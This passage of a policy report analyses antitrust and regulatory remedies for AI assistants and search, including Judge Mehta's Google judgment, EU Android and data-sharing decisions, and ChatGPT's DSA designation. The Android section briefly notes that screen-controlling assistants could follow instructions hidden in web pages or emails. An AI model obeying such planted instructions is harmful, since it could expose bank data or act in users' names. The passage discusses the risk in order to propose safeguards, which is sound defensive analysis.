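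The largest gap in the evidence is about lasting beliefs. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and support for policies, but the shift may fade within days, or one answer may matter little among everything else a person reads. A better study would randomly assign people to use one assistant, several assistants or only ranked links for six months. It would test them at the end and again some months later on what they knew about disputed subjects, how sure they were, and whether they could state the arguments on each side.

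Even that study could miss part of the effect, because a participant who used only one assistant would still hear what friends and colleagues had found elsewhere. If nearly everyone relied on the same assistant, people would be less likely to learn from each other what it left out, and an experiment on a few thousand people can't reproduce that.

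## Remedies that open distribution

Rivals can limit the reach of one company's errors only if people come across those rivals. Judge Mehta's judgment restricts the contracts that put Google in front of users. European regulators have relied on choice screens and, more recently, on opening the phone's own features to rivals.

### The new rules for Google's contracts

Google's old Android contracts tied its app store to Chrome and its search bar, and rewarded phone makers for leaving out rivals. Judge Mehta's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, bars Google from requiring phone makers to take Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini in order to license any of its other apps. It also bars Google from making a licence or a payment conditional on a phone maker leaving out a rival search engine, browser or assistant.

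Google may still pay for placement, but its payment for one spot on one phone can't depend on what the phone maker does with another spot or another phone, even one of the same model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Google offers Samsung $3 for each phone on which Gemini is the main assistant. Samsung could make ChatGPT the main assistant on 4 million of its 10 million phones and still collect $18 million for the other 6 million. Similar rules apply to Apple, which could choose another search engine for Safari's private mode without losing what Google pays for the ordinary mode.

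Every such agreement must end within a year. Google had proposed longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without a penalty. In its December opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this because Google's partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else. A fixed end date means a phone maker has to make a new decision instead of staying with Google by doing nothing, and rivals know when to bid. The court was in effect replacing a default with an active choice, for companies instead of users. Google can still outbid rivals that earn less from each search.

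Google wanted looser rules for Gemini than for search. Its draft would have let it withhold Google Maps or YouTube from a phone maker that did not also carry Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. Judge Mehta saw no evidence for the claim about Microsoft. He applied the same rules to Gemini and search because he did not want Google to repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

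He also banned the conditions themselves, whether or not a contract mentions them, so Google can't turn away a phone maker for preferring another assistant. But he refused to add a general ban on exclusive contracts, because an American injunction has to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. If Google finds a form of exclusivity that the judgment doesn't list, the plaintiffs will have to go back to court.

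The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years. Google had asked for three years and the plaintiffs for ten. Mehta thought a ten-year decree could become outdated as AI developed, so he allowed one year to set up the remedies and five for them to work. For four years after the judgment expires, the plaintiffs can still sue over earlier violations and ask him to extend Google's obligations.

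Mehta did not expect the contract rules to be enough. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google". A phone maker that is free to choose Bing may still prefer Google, which is partly why Mehta also ordered Google to share search data.

### Why the rules cover assistants

Google objected that assistants were outside the markets it had monopolised and had played no part in the finding against it. Mehta cited the Microsoft case in response. Microsoft had acted illegally against middleware, software such as the Netscape browser that could run on several operating systems and so made Windows less important. The remedies a court later chose also covered server technology that had not featured in the original violation. The court asked whether this technology could work similarly to middleware and had a reasonable chance of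 weakening the restraint on competition.

Mehta thought assistants passed this test easily. People were using them to find information, and Apple was considering adding one to Safari as a search option. Google had also strengthened the argument by building AI Overviews and AI Mode into its search engine. At the liability stage, by contrast, he had given little weight to the effect on Branch, a company with a different kind of search technology, because Branch said it did not compete with web search.

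The two sides then disagreed about which AI products to include. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered anything that used generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google wanted a short list, mostly of phone apps. Mehta started from the plaintiffs' version but limited it to products with general question-answering as one of their main functions.

The words "among its principal functions" could become important as assistants turn into agents. A general assistant that also books taxis would still count, because answering questions remains one of its main uses. An agent that only books travel probably would not, so Google might be able to attach conditions to such an agent that it can't attach to Gemini.

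### The remedies Mehta refused

Chrome's default search setting accounts for about 20 percent of American searches, and no contract rule can open it to rivals because Google owns the browser. The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome. Their economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move 7 percent of the market to rivals, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

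Breaking up a company requires stronger legal proof than restricting its conduct, and Mehta could not find that Google's illegal contracts had contributed enough to its dominance to justify a breakup. Google's quality and investment had also contributed. More than 80 percent of Chrome's users are outside the United States, while the case concerned the American market. Chrome also depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could maintain its quality. The plaintiffs also proposed a sale of Android after five years if competition had not recovered, but even Chipty thought this "seemed to go too far".

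Mehta also declined to stop Google from favouring Gemini within Chrome and Android, because he did not want to deny it a method that its competitors use. Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp, xAI puts Grok in X, and Perplexity has launched a browser built around its own answer engine. The decision is fair to Google as a competitor in AI, but few of those companies can promote an assistant in anything as widely used as Chrome.

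The plaintiffs' choice screens would have asked people to pick a search engine when they first used a device or browser, and again every year. Mehta objected that courts should not design products and that nobody had accused Google of breaking the law by using its own search engine in its own browser. He also doubted the screens would achieve much. One of the plaintiffs' economists had testified that they would shift less than 1 percent of the American market, in line with the simulation by Allcott and colleagues.

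A ban on default payments was the hardest remedy to dismiss, because Mehta accepted that it could open the market. Chipty predicted that up to 31 percent of searches could go to rivals, but Mehta found this too speculative because it assumed that phone makers and browser developers would promptly switch to another search engine.

If Google were banned from paying to be the default search engine, the companies it pays might keep it as the default anyway. Google would then have the same traffic and save the roughly $20 billion a year that it pays Apple. If the companies did switch, the new search engine would probably pay them less, since it would no longer have to outbid Google. Executives from Samsung and Motorola expected lower payments, and Mozilla feared that they could put Firefox out of business. A ban meant to help small search engines might therefore reduce competition among browsers.

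The objection that ending the payments would give Google a windfall is weaker than it looks. It applies mainly to the short term, and Google presumably gets something in return for the $20 billion it pays Apple. Apple's Eddy Cue said he couldn't disagree that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

Mehta also cited a simulation by Allcott and colleagues in which making Bing the default everywhere left users much worse off. The whole effect occurs on Chrome, so the simulation is poor evidence of what would happen if Google were banned from paying Apple or Samsung.

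In a footnote, Judge Mehta mentioned a compromise that neither side had developed, under which Google could pay for searches but not for being the default. Suppose Apple made Bing the default in Safari and half of Safari's users went back to Google. Apple would still earn a share of the revenue from their Google searches, so it would lose less revenue by trying Bing. Mehta said he had too little evidence to judge this compromise, but he left open the possibility of adopting it or a full ban on payments later.

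### The appeal

The Justice Department and the states have appealed the decision to allow default payments, and Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins outright, the remedies, including the rules on Gemini, will be overturned along with the finding.

Law360 reported that both sides asked for argument as early as 9 December, but the court does not appear to have announced a date by early December.

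The plaintiffs can point out that Mehta himself found the reasons for a payment ban sound. But appeals courts usually give trial judges wide freedom in choosing remedies, and the court hearing this appeal held in the Microsoft case that a violation doesn't automatically justify whatever remedy would create the most competition. Even if the plaintiffs win, Mehta may have to hold another hearing, perhaps on the compromise in his footnote. Contracts that Google signed when the judgment took effect must end by February 2027, so the first annual round of bidding could come before a ruling.

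### Choice screens in Europe and Russia

Choice screens have not failed everywhere, although Mehta's doubts about them drew on European experience. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, studied three attempts to reduce Google's dominance of search on Android phones. For each attempt, they compared the change in Google's share with the change in countries that had no new rules. If Google's share fell 3 percentage points in a country with a remedy and 2 in a similar country without one, they would attribute 1 point to the remedy.

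| Place | What changed | Fall in Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | New phones showed a choice screen during setup | Less than 1 point |
| Russia | All Android users could choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru | More than 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers became free to negotiate a different default | More than 10 points |

In the working-paper version, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimated the falls at under 2 points in Europe, about 7 in Russia and about 12 in Turkey. The Russian estimate in particular depends on the details of the analysis, but both versions show a large gap between Europe and the other two.

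Part of the gap arose because Russia's screen reached people who already had an Android phone, while Europe's reached only those setting up a new one. The working paper estimated that showing the European screen on every Android device would have had an effect of about 3 points.

The choices on the screen also mattered. Russians were offered Yandex, a well-known search engine that could compete with Google on quality, while Europeans saw a changing list that sometimes left out Google's strongest local rival. The working paper estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points if the list had always included that rival. Both estimates are rough and come from the version with the larger European effect.

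Rivals had to bid for places on the European choice screen in 2020, and the winners paid Google for each user who installed their search engine. Ostrovsky, in *Choice Screen Auctions*, shows how this could exclude more popular search engines. For example, a search engine that makes €10 from each user could outbid one that makes €4, even if the first attracts only 1 in every 100 people who see it on the screen and the second attracts 10.

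Suppose search engine A earns €10 from each installation and users choose it 1% of the times it appears on the choice screen, while B earns €4 and users choose it 10% of the time. If they pay for each installation, A can bid up to €10 and B only €4, so A wins the place. If they pay for each appearance, a place is worth 10 cents to A and 40 cents to B, so B wins. Google charged for each installation, which favoured search engines that earned a lot from a few users. But Decarolis and colleagues found that the gains still went to credible competitors and not just to companies that exploited the auction.

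Google had also tried a gentler version. From April 2019, people who opened its app store after an update saw separate lists of search apps and browsers and could install as many as they liked, according to the online appendix by Decarolis and colleagues. Installing an extra search app changes much less than replacing the one in the phone's search bar.

The Russian result fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people were much more willing to choose Bing after they had tried it. A choice screen helps a rival that people already know and like. Yandex was such a rival in Russia, but Bing mostly wasn't in the United States.

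Turkey's remedy is closer to the American judgment because it changed contracts and did not require users to choose. It worked because Yandex had the money and the motive to compete for default positions. By September 2025, Microsoft had won no new default for Bing, though it believed AI had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop. OpenAI may have more success, since Apple and Samsung customers already ask for its product by name.

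Someone also has to check that a choice screen appears. Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a choice of browsers from 2010, but a technical error hid the screen from about 15 million people between May 2011 and July 2012. Those users were unlikely to complain because they didn't know they were meant to see it. The Commission fined the company €561 million.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

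In its July 2026 decision on Android, the European Commission aims to make rival assistants work as well on the phone as Gemini does by letting them use voice activation and take actions inside other apps.

Both features depend on the operating system. To hear its name while the screen is off, an assistant needs the phone to listen continuously without draining the battery, which an ordinary app can't arrange. To book a taxi, the assistant needs either a connection that the taxi app provides for assistants or permission to read the screen and press buttons as a person would. In each case, the company that controls Android decides which assistants get access.

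This access creates a security problem. An assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could also read a bank balance or send messages in its user's name. Even an honest assistant might follow instructions hidden in a web page or email.

Attackers can also trick Gemini in this way, so the danger doesn't justify reserving the features for Google. It does justify conditions, such as independent security tests and a confirmation before each payment, if Gemini must meet them too. Requiring only outside assistants to ask before every tap would be safe but would make them tiresome to use. Testers could check for this kind of unequal treatment by giving Gemini and a rival the same hundred tasks on the same phone, then comparing how many each completed and how often each had to ask permission.

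If Google does the work late or badly, the Commission will have to bring a separate case for a breach before it can fine the company.

### Visible defaults and hidden suppliers

These remedies suit some of the ways assistants spread much better than others.

| Remedy | Gemini preinstalled on a phone | Google's models inside Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on conditions, one-year contracts | Phone makers can offer a rival without losing other Google apps | Could let other suppliers bid every year, if the rules apply |
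| Ban on default payments | Google can't outbid rivals for the position | Little effect, as Apple reportedly pays Google |
| Choice screen | Helps rivals that people already know | No effect, because Siri would appear as one option |
| Sale of Chrome | Google loses one place to promote Gemini | No effect |
| Access to Android's features | Rivals can do more of what Gemini does | No effect |

A choice screen for assistants might work more like the search choice screen in Russia than the ones in the rest of Europe, because many people who saw it would already be using ChatGPT. It would probably be best to open the phone's features to competing assistants first and then ask people to choose.

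The main beneficiary of a choice screen could be the company that already leads the market. If 5 percentage points of web visits moved from Gemini to ChatGPT, the concentration score for assistants would rise from about 3,970 to 4,340. Google would have less power over phones, but more people would rely on OpenAI for answers. A regulator more concerned with variety might prefer a screen that always included some smaller assistants, though the European experience suggests few people would pick a name they didn't recognise.

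The search default affects who sees Google's AI Overviews more than any rule about assistants does. If Apple made another search engine the default in Safari, people who typed questions there would stop seeing Google's summaries unless they switched back. Limits on search contracts therefore indirectly affect one of the most widely used answer engines, but they can't change what people see when they go to Google themselves.

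It is less clear how the judgment applies to Google's models in Siri. Mehta named Siri among the Apple features for which Google may not attach conditions to its payments, and defined payment broadly enough to include a licence on favourable terms. He also set a one-year limit on any agreement that requires a company to use or distribute a Google AI product in the United States. Apple and Google describe their agreement as multi-year.

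That would be a problem for Google only if the models count as a Google AI product and the agreement requires Apple to use them. Google could reply that it supplies a component of Apple's assistant. The plaintiffs could reply that a general language model answers questions on every subject under any brand, and that the definition covers software as well as finished apps. If the plaintiffs are right, other developers could compete every year to supply Siri. Otherwise, Google could supply the assistants on millions of American phones for years without the annual competition it faces for a visible default.

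## Remedies that share search data and results

Judge Mehta and the European Commission have ordered Google to share some of the information its rivals lack, to help them match the quality of its results. Mehta's order covers a list of the pages in Google's index, some user data and live search results. The Commission's order covers only search data, but rivals will get it daily.

### What rivals get under the American judgment

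The US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give qualifying rivals a list of the pages in its web index. For each page, the list gives the address, any duplicates, the dates when Google first saw it and last crawled it, a spam score and a device-type marker. It leaves out the page's text and its place in Google's rankings.

Such a list gives a rival's crawler the addresses of pages to visit, including pages it could not reach by following links. For example, a small search engine could find a village history society's website even if no site it had crawled linked there. The rival would still have to fetch the page and decide how to rank it. Google must provide the list within 30 days after a rival qualifies, unless Google gets more time. The judgment sets no schedule for updates, so pages created later could be missing.

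Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. GLUE is a statistical model built on what people did on the results page, and RankEmbed is trained to match a query with pages that may use different words. Rivals get the data that went into these systems, but not the algorithms or the trained models. Google has to provide the data at least twice during the judgment's six years, and the court will decide how many more times. Two deliveries could help a rival learn how people describe a dishwasher fault, but would be little help with searches for this week's news.

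Rivals pay Google the marginal cost of the index list and the user data, meaning what it costs Google to produce one more copy. If an extra copy cost Google $5,000 to prepare, a rival would owe $5,000, however valuable the data was.

Live results come through syndication, in which one search engine supplies its results to another company's product. For five years, a rival can send Google the queries it chooses and get back ranked web results, spelling corrections and some extras, such as maps and images, that Google already supplies to other customers. Google wanted to keep its usual display rules, which can require a "Powered by Google" label or forbid changing the order of the results. Mehta agreed with the plaintiffs that these rules would produce Google clones and stop a company like OpenAI from repackaging the results.

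Rivals get live results from Google on terms at least as good as those of its other syndication customers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia did not set the price at marginal cost because it said such cheap results could harm companies that already sell search results and discourage new ones from starting.

In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its American queries. The cap then falls over five years, because Mehta wants rivals to build their own search engines. He noted that Brave came to rely entirely on its own index within about two years. A licence lasts five years even if it begins late in the judgment's term. DuckDuckGo had warned that Google could otherwise drag out negotiations until little time remained.

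### Who qualifies, and who supervises Google

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use these remedies. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, and pose no risk to American national security. It must also show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search text adverts. The words "or with" help assistant makers, which may compete with search engines without running one. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies after consulting a committee of experts.

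Companies have to qualify again every year. The plaintiffs called this unnecessary red tape and preferred to investigate companies that behaved suspiciously. Google warned that a company could qualify, abandon its plans and misuse the data. Mehta sided with Google, since an investigation might begin only after the damage was done. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew without difficulty.

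The Technical Committee has five expert members. The Justice Department, one group of states and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which can inspect Google's source code, interview its staff and investigate complaints from rivals. The committee also advises on how often Google should share user data and how quickly the syndication cap should fall. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* describes both as among the judgment's most consequential aspects. But the committee can't punish Google, and Google can object to its recommendations before Judge Mehta. Both sides assured Mehta that they would bring him only the most important disputes, but he wrote that he was sceptical.

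### Whether any American data has moved

The court appointed the first three committee members on 21 January 2026, and in August the parties were still discussing how to protect the committee's staff from legal claims (US Department of Justice, *Status Report*, 2026).

They also disagreed about whether Google could see confidential information that rivals gave the committee. A small company explaining which data it needs may have to reveal what it plans to build. The US Department of Justice argued that the remedies would fail if rivals could not share such information safely. At a hearing in May, Mehta said he didn't want disclosure concerns to deter the committee from gathering what it needed.

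Google has asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and results during its appeal. It argues that it can't undo a disclosure, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. If Google handed over the data and then won its appeal, its rivals would already have learned from the data. Mehta refused the request in May but left Google free to ask again. The sharing was still months away, and his reason, quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), was that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference" for the harm.

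In October the two sides returned to court over how to carry out the judgment. Google said that the Justice Department and the states were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. There is no public sign that any rival has received data or live results under the judgment, which took effect in February 2026. The judgment's six-year term is already running, although the syndication licences are partly protected from the delay because they last a fixed five years.

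### Google's first European dataset

Europe's experience shows that a company can share an enormous amount of data without helping its rivals much. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising personal data. Google opened a programme to license this data in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect.

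According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the full dataset has about 30 billion rows a quarter. It lists queries, the results Google showed, their average rank, and how often people saw and clicked them. It identifies location no more precisely than by country. Google releases each quarter's data a quarter late, so searches are about three to six months old when they reach rivals, depending on when in the quarter they were made, and 4.5 months old on average.

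Google includes a query in the data it shares only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Suppose 80 signed-in people search for the same dishwasher fault. Twenty type "XJ40 error E27", twenty type "XJ40 E27 fix", twenty type "dishwasher XJ40 flashing E27" and twenty ask the question in Estonian. No wording reaches 30, so Google leaves out all 80 searches, and a rival can't learn from them which page solved the problem.

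Popular queries such as "facebook" easily pass Google's rule, but Rijo reports that the rule stripped out more than 90 percent of unique queries. The Cliqz experiment suggests that extra data helps most with rare queries, so the rule removes the data that rivals need most.

A further rule removes information about results, and it affects the smallest countries most. Google gives figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users saw it in a given country on a given type of device. A query could pass the worldwide test because thousands of Germans typed it, yet the dataset could still lack the figures for a page that only four signed-in users in Luxembourg saw on their phones.

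### The Commission's new terms

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026, C(2026) 5091, replaces this arrangement. The Commission rejected Google's anonymisation method, a price based on the data's value, a three-year limit on access and the exclusion of AI chatbots, all of which Google had defended.

| | Google's European programme | Commission's decision | American judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
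| Search data | Every quarter, a quarter late | Daily records | At least twice in six years |
| Location | Country | Small statistical region | Not fixed in the judgment |
| Price | Based on value, in Google's view | Based on Google's costs | Marginal cost |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Five years | During the six-year judgment |
| AI assistants | Google wanted to exclude them | Eligible if they search the web | Eligible if they meet the conditions |
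| List of indexed pages | No | No | Yes |
| Live results | No | No | Yes, with a falling cap |

The regions are the EU's NUTS 3 areas, which typically have between 150,000 and 800,000 people. More precise location data helps with a query like "recycling centre opening hours", because the best page differs from town to town. A rival could also use daily records to see which pages people choose while a story is still news.

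Licensing on these terms starts in January 2027, and companies that take the data must pass external audits. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports DuckDuckGo's complaint that nobody outside Google has to check the figures Google supplies about its costs and filters. DuckDuckGo would benefit from cheaper and fuller data, but its complaint is reasonable. If Google overstated its costs, a price based on them would be too high. And if Google said a filter had removed 5 percent of queries when it had removed 30 percent, a rival that saw only the remaining queries could not detect the error.

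### Rare queries and privacy

Google's 30-user rule is a crude protection against a real danger. People type things into a search box that they would not tell a friend, and unusual searches can reveal who typed them. These invented queries show why it is hard to separate useful searches from dangerous ones.

| Query | Use to a rival | Risk to the person who typed it |
|---|---|---|
| weather Paris | Almost none | Almost none |
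| XJ40 error E27 | High | Low |
| Anna Tamm Saaremaa unpaid debts | Low | High, if Anna typed it |
| clinical trial for a very rare disease, Saaremaa | High | High |

Removing every rare query protects Anna but also discards the harmless dishwasher code. A filter that looked for names and addresses could keep the code and drop Anna's query. The search about the clinical trial is harder to filter, because the same details that make it useful could identify the person who typed it.

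More precise location data adds to the risk. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a country of 10 million has about 100 patients, while a region of 300,000 has about three. Someone who knew one of those three could guess who had searched for the trial, and the date of the search would narrow the possibilities further. The guess might be wrong, since a relative or a doctor could have typed the query, but a wrong guess can also do harm.

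The EU protects the data in layers. Google first removes direct identifiers and makes other details less precise. Contracts and audits then restrict what rivals can do with the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, commented on a draft of these measures in May 2026 (Talus, 2026). It wanted the Commission to state clearly that the technical changes come first. In its view, contracts should deal only with whatever small risk remains, and the overall risk of identifying someone should be insignificant in practice.

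The order of the layers matters because a contract binds only the company that signs it. A search engine has good reason not to look for Anna Tamm in the data because it could lose its licence. That threat wouldn't deter a thief who copied the data from its servers, so the data needs to be fairly safe even after a leak.

Talus also pointed out that the anonymisation covers only the person who made the search. If a neighbour looked up Anna's debts, the neighbour's identity might be removed from the data while Anna's name stayed in it. Google and the company receiving the data would both have to comply with Europe's general privacy law when handling her details.

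Talus expected the inclusion of AI chatbots to affect both how companies reuse the data and how they might identify people in it. For example, an assistant's maker might hold a conversation in which a user from Saaremaa asked about the same clinical trial on the same day. Matching that conversation with the search record could link the record to an account. A model trained on rare queries might also repeat one to a stranger. The Board had at first understood that companies could use the data to train any of their AI models, although the draft contained some prohibitions. It did not endorse the draft as a whole, and urged the Commission to monitor how well the measures worked.

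In the American case, the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee must settle the privacy safeguards before Google shares any user data. Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Mehta accepted that the data is likely to contain highly sensitive information even with the safeguards. He barred rivals from selling the data or passing it on without permission, and said the number of deliveries should partly depend on how useful the data still is after the safeguards are applied.

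Google's privacy arguments also protect its business, which is a reason to check them but not to dismiss them. To check them, outside experts could try to identify volunteers in a sample of the anonymised data, and a small search engine could then train on the same sample. If the experts failed and the search engine's results for rare queries improved, Google would have few grounds left to object.

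### What an assistant could do with click data

Click data can help an assistant find pages, but not describe a dispute fairly or choose which caveats to keep. The data is also useful mainly to companies that rank pages themselves. OpenAI has its own index and could use the data to improve it. An assistant that gets all its results from Brave has no ranking to improve, although Brave could apply for the data.

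The order of results matters less to an assistant than to a person. Most people look at only the first few links, so moving the best page from eighth place to first helps them a great deal. An assistant that reads the first ten links would have found that page anyway, but moving a page from fortieth place to eighth could change its answer. Click data is therefore most valuable to an assistant when it brings an obscure page into the results the assistant reads, which again means data on rare queries.

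The estimated gain from Google's data was small for a company as established as Bing. A new index built for an assistant could gain more because, like Cliqz, it may have almost no data on many queries. The European data would also include web addresses that Google had returned for rare queries, which could partly make up for the lack of an index list.

### Why live results may matter more

Live results would help an assistant sooner, since it could base its answers on them from the first day. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects syndication to help rivals in the short term, and index and user data to help in the medium term. But the American judgment limits live results in several ways that could matter a lot for assistants.

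The most serious restriction is that Google has to answer queries only from human users in the United States, which excludes "synthetic queries." The judgment doesn't define that term, so it's unclear whether it covers searches that software writes to answer a person's question. Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Can I take my dog on the train to Boston, and is there a hotel near the station that allows dogs?" The assistant might turn this into two searches, one about the railway's rules and one about hotels.

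If those searches count as synthetic, an assistant could send Google little more than the user's own words, which often make a poor search query. If they don't, one long research task could generate hundreds of searches at Google's expense. A sensible compromise might allow a limited number of searches per user question. Without such a rule, OpenAI could easily qualify and still get little from syndication.

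Google also doesn't have to provide results from FastSearch, the faster system that grounds its own Gemini models, as FindLaw notes. Rivals are entitled to the same speed as Google's other syndication customers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) calls for rivals to get the same speed and performance as Google's own products. The difference could be noticeable when an assistant runs several searches before it starts to write.

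The 40 percent cap could be generous or strict, depending on which questions the court counts. Suppose an assistant gets 100 million questions a year and searches the web for 30 million of them. It could send Google 40 million queries if every question counts, which is more than it needs, but only 12 million if the court counts just the questions that lead to a search.

Even 12 million might be enough at first. A company whose own index handled the easier 80 percent of queries would need to send Google only the other 20 percent. The cap would start to limit the company once it fell below 20 percent, which would happen in the fourth year if, for example, it fell in equal steps from 40 percent to 8. By then the company would need its own answers to the hardest queries, and the judgment bars it from training its language models on the results it got from Google.

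The Commission's decision does not give European assistants live search results. An assistant without its own index would still have to license results from another company or copy them, however good its click data was.

### Whose view of the web

Syndication can give people more assistants to choose from while making all of them depend more on Google. October's web visits allow a rough estimate of this effect. If each assistant had its own index and every visit involved one search, Google's index would serve about 25 percent of visits, all of them to Gemini. If every rival then sent 40 percent of its searches to Google, that share would rise to about 55 percent. The true increase would be smaller because some assistants already use Google's results indirectly.

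The assistants could still give different answers. One might read Google's top three links, while another might read the top thirty or combine Google's results with its own. Mehta's decision to let rivals rearrange the results makes such differences easier. But if Google ranked a good page five-hundredth, the assistants probably wouldn't find it through Google.

Click data also reflects Google's ranking, because people can click only on what Google shows them, and they click most on what it puts first. A rival that copied the most-clicked results would largely reproduce that ranking. To avoid this, it could compare each page's share of clicks with the usual share for that position. If pages in fifth place usually get 5 percent of clicks and one gets 12 percent, Google has probably ranked that page too low. The rival could move it up, producing a different and perhaps better list.

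The index list leaves rivals the most freedom because it includes sites such as the village history society's without rating their quality, apart from a spam score that rivals can ignore. It also takes the most work to use, so it will probably do little for competition in the first year or two. But it may add more variety to answers than the live results, which rivals are likely to want first.

The companies that gain most from shared data may already be large. A hypothetical $200,000 yearly security audit would cost $2 per user for a search engine with 100,000 users, but only 0.02 cents per user for an assistant with a billion. OpenAI also has the engineers to turn raw data into a better index. If it made the best use of Google's data, people would have a stronger alternative to Google, but smaller assistants might find it even harder to compete with ChatGPT.

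## Remedies that make assistants answerable

Shared data and open phones may give people more assistants to choose from, but they don't make a company answer for what its assistant tells people. Suppose an assistant wrongly says that a local roofing firm has lost its licence. Whether the company behind the assistant is accountable for that answer depends on four tests:

- Inspection. Can outsiders see where the claim came from and why the assistant used it?
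- Contest. Can the roofer challenge the answer and get it corrected?
- Exit. Can users move to another assistant without much trouble?
- Penalty. Can a court or regulator make the company pay for a bad answer?

The competition remedies mostly help with exit.

| Remedy | Inspection | Contest | Exit | Penalty for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Google's contracts | No | No | Phone makers can offer rivals | No |
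| Choice screens | No | No | Helps rivals that people already know | No |
| Android access for rival assistants | No | No | Rivals work better on the phone | No |
| Shared search data and results | Rivals see what people searched for and clicked | No | Rivals can improve | No |
| EU ban on self-preferencing in search | The Commission can investigate rankings | Rival services can complain | Rivals become easier to find | Only for favouring Google's own services |

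Google can face penalties for breaking any of these rules. But it could obey them all while Gemini went on misinforming people about roofers.

Exit puts some pressure on a company, but only if users know that something is wrong. People who read the false claim about the roofer have no reason to leave the assistant. The roofer can't solve her problem by leaving either, because the people using it are her customers. Exit works better alongside inspection. If researchers published error rates for several assistants, people could move to a more accurate one, and the companies would have a reason to improve.

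### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties on content, risk and transparency, with the strictest rules for services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to March, more than three times the threshold.

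OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that ChatGPT creates, including risks to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo an independent audit every year, open internal data to approved researchers and publish a repository of its adverts. The maximum fine is 6 percent of global annual revenue, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026).

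Before an election, for example, OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT might give voters the wrong polling date or misdescribe a party's policies, and address those risks. An auditor would check this work, researchers could request data to test it, and the Commission could investigate if it looked inadequate. OpenAI would have some control over the process. It writes the risk assessment, and *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that the company chooses its own auditor. The public may also have to wait until spring 2028 to see the assessment and audit, since the first companies under these rules published theirs about 15 months after their duties began.

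It is unclear whether the DSA's duties cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Citing Politico, Stan reports that the duties largely exclude conversation. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the duties could reach further. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as a related system. The Commission also designated ChatGPT as a whole, not a separate search product. They note, however, that the Snapchat designation covered the social network and not the messaging service. The day after ChatGPT's designation, Hoeijmakers wrote that the Commission had not yet published its full decision,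 so the exact scope remained unclear.

The narrow reading would be hard to apply. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT's software determines when a question needs a search. Two people could ask about the same drug, and the DSA could cover only one of the answers. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, which would probably make its answers worse. Treating the choice of whether to search as part of the search engine would be more sensible. The Commission could then ask why ChatGPT had answered a question about polling dates from memory.

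Researchers' access to data may be the most useful part of the designation. OpenAI has to assess risks to media pluralism, so researchers could ask for records of which news sites ChatGPT retrieves and cites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Researchers without special approval can use any data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right is less useful for ChatGPT, which shows each answer to one person, than for a social network, where many posts are public.

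Some of the duties don't fit assistants well. A very large service that recommends content must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling its users. On a social network, this could be a feed in date order. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting ChatGPT's users turn off memory and use temporary chats might satisfy the rule. But even then, someone can reveal her job, health and politics in a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use these details in its next answer, which most users would be frustrated to go without.

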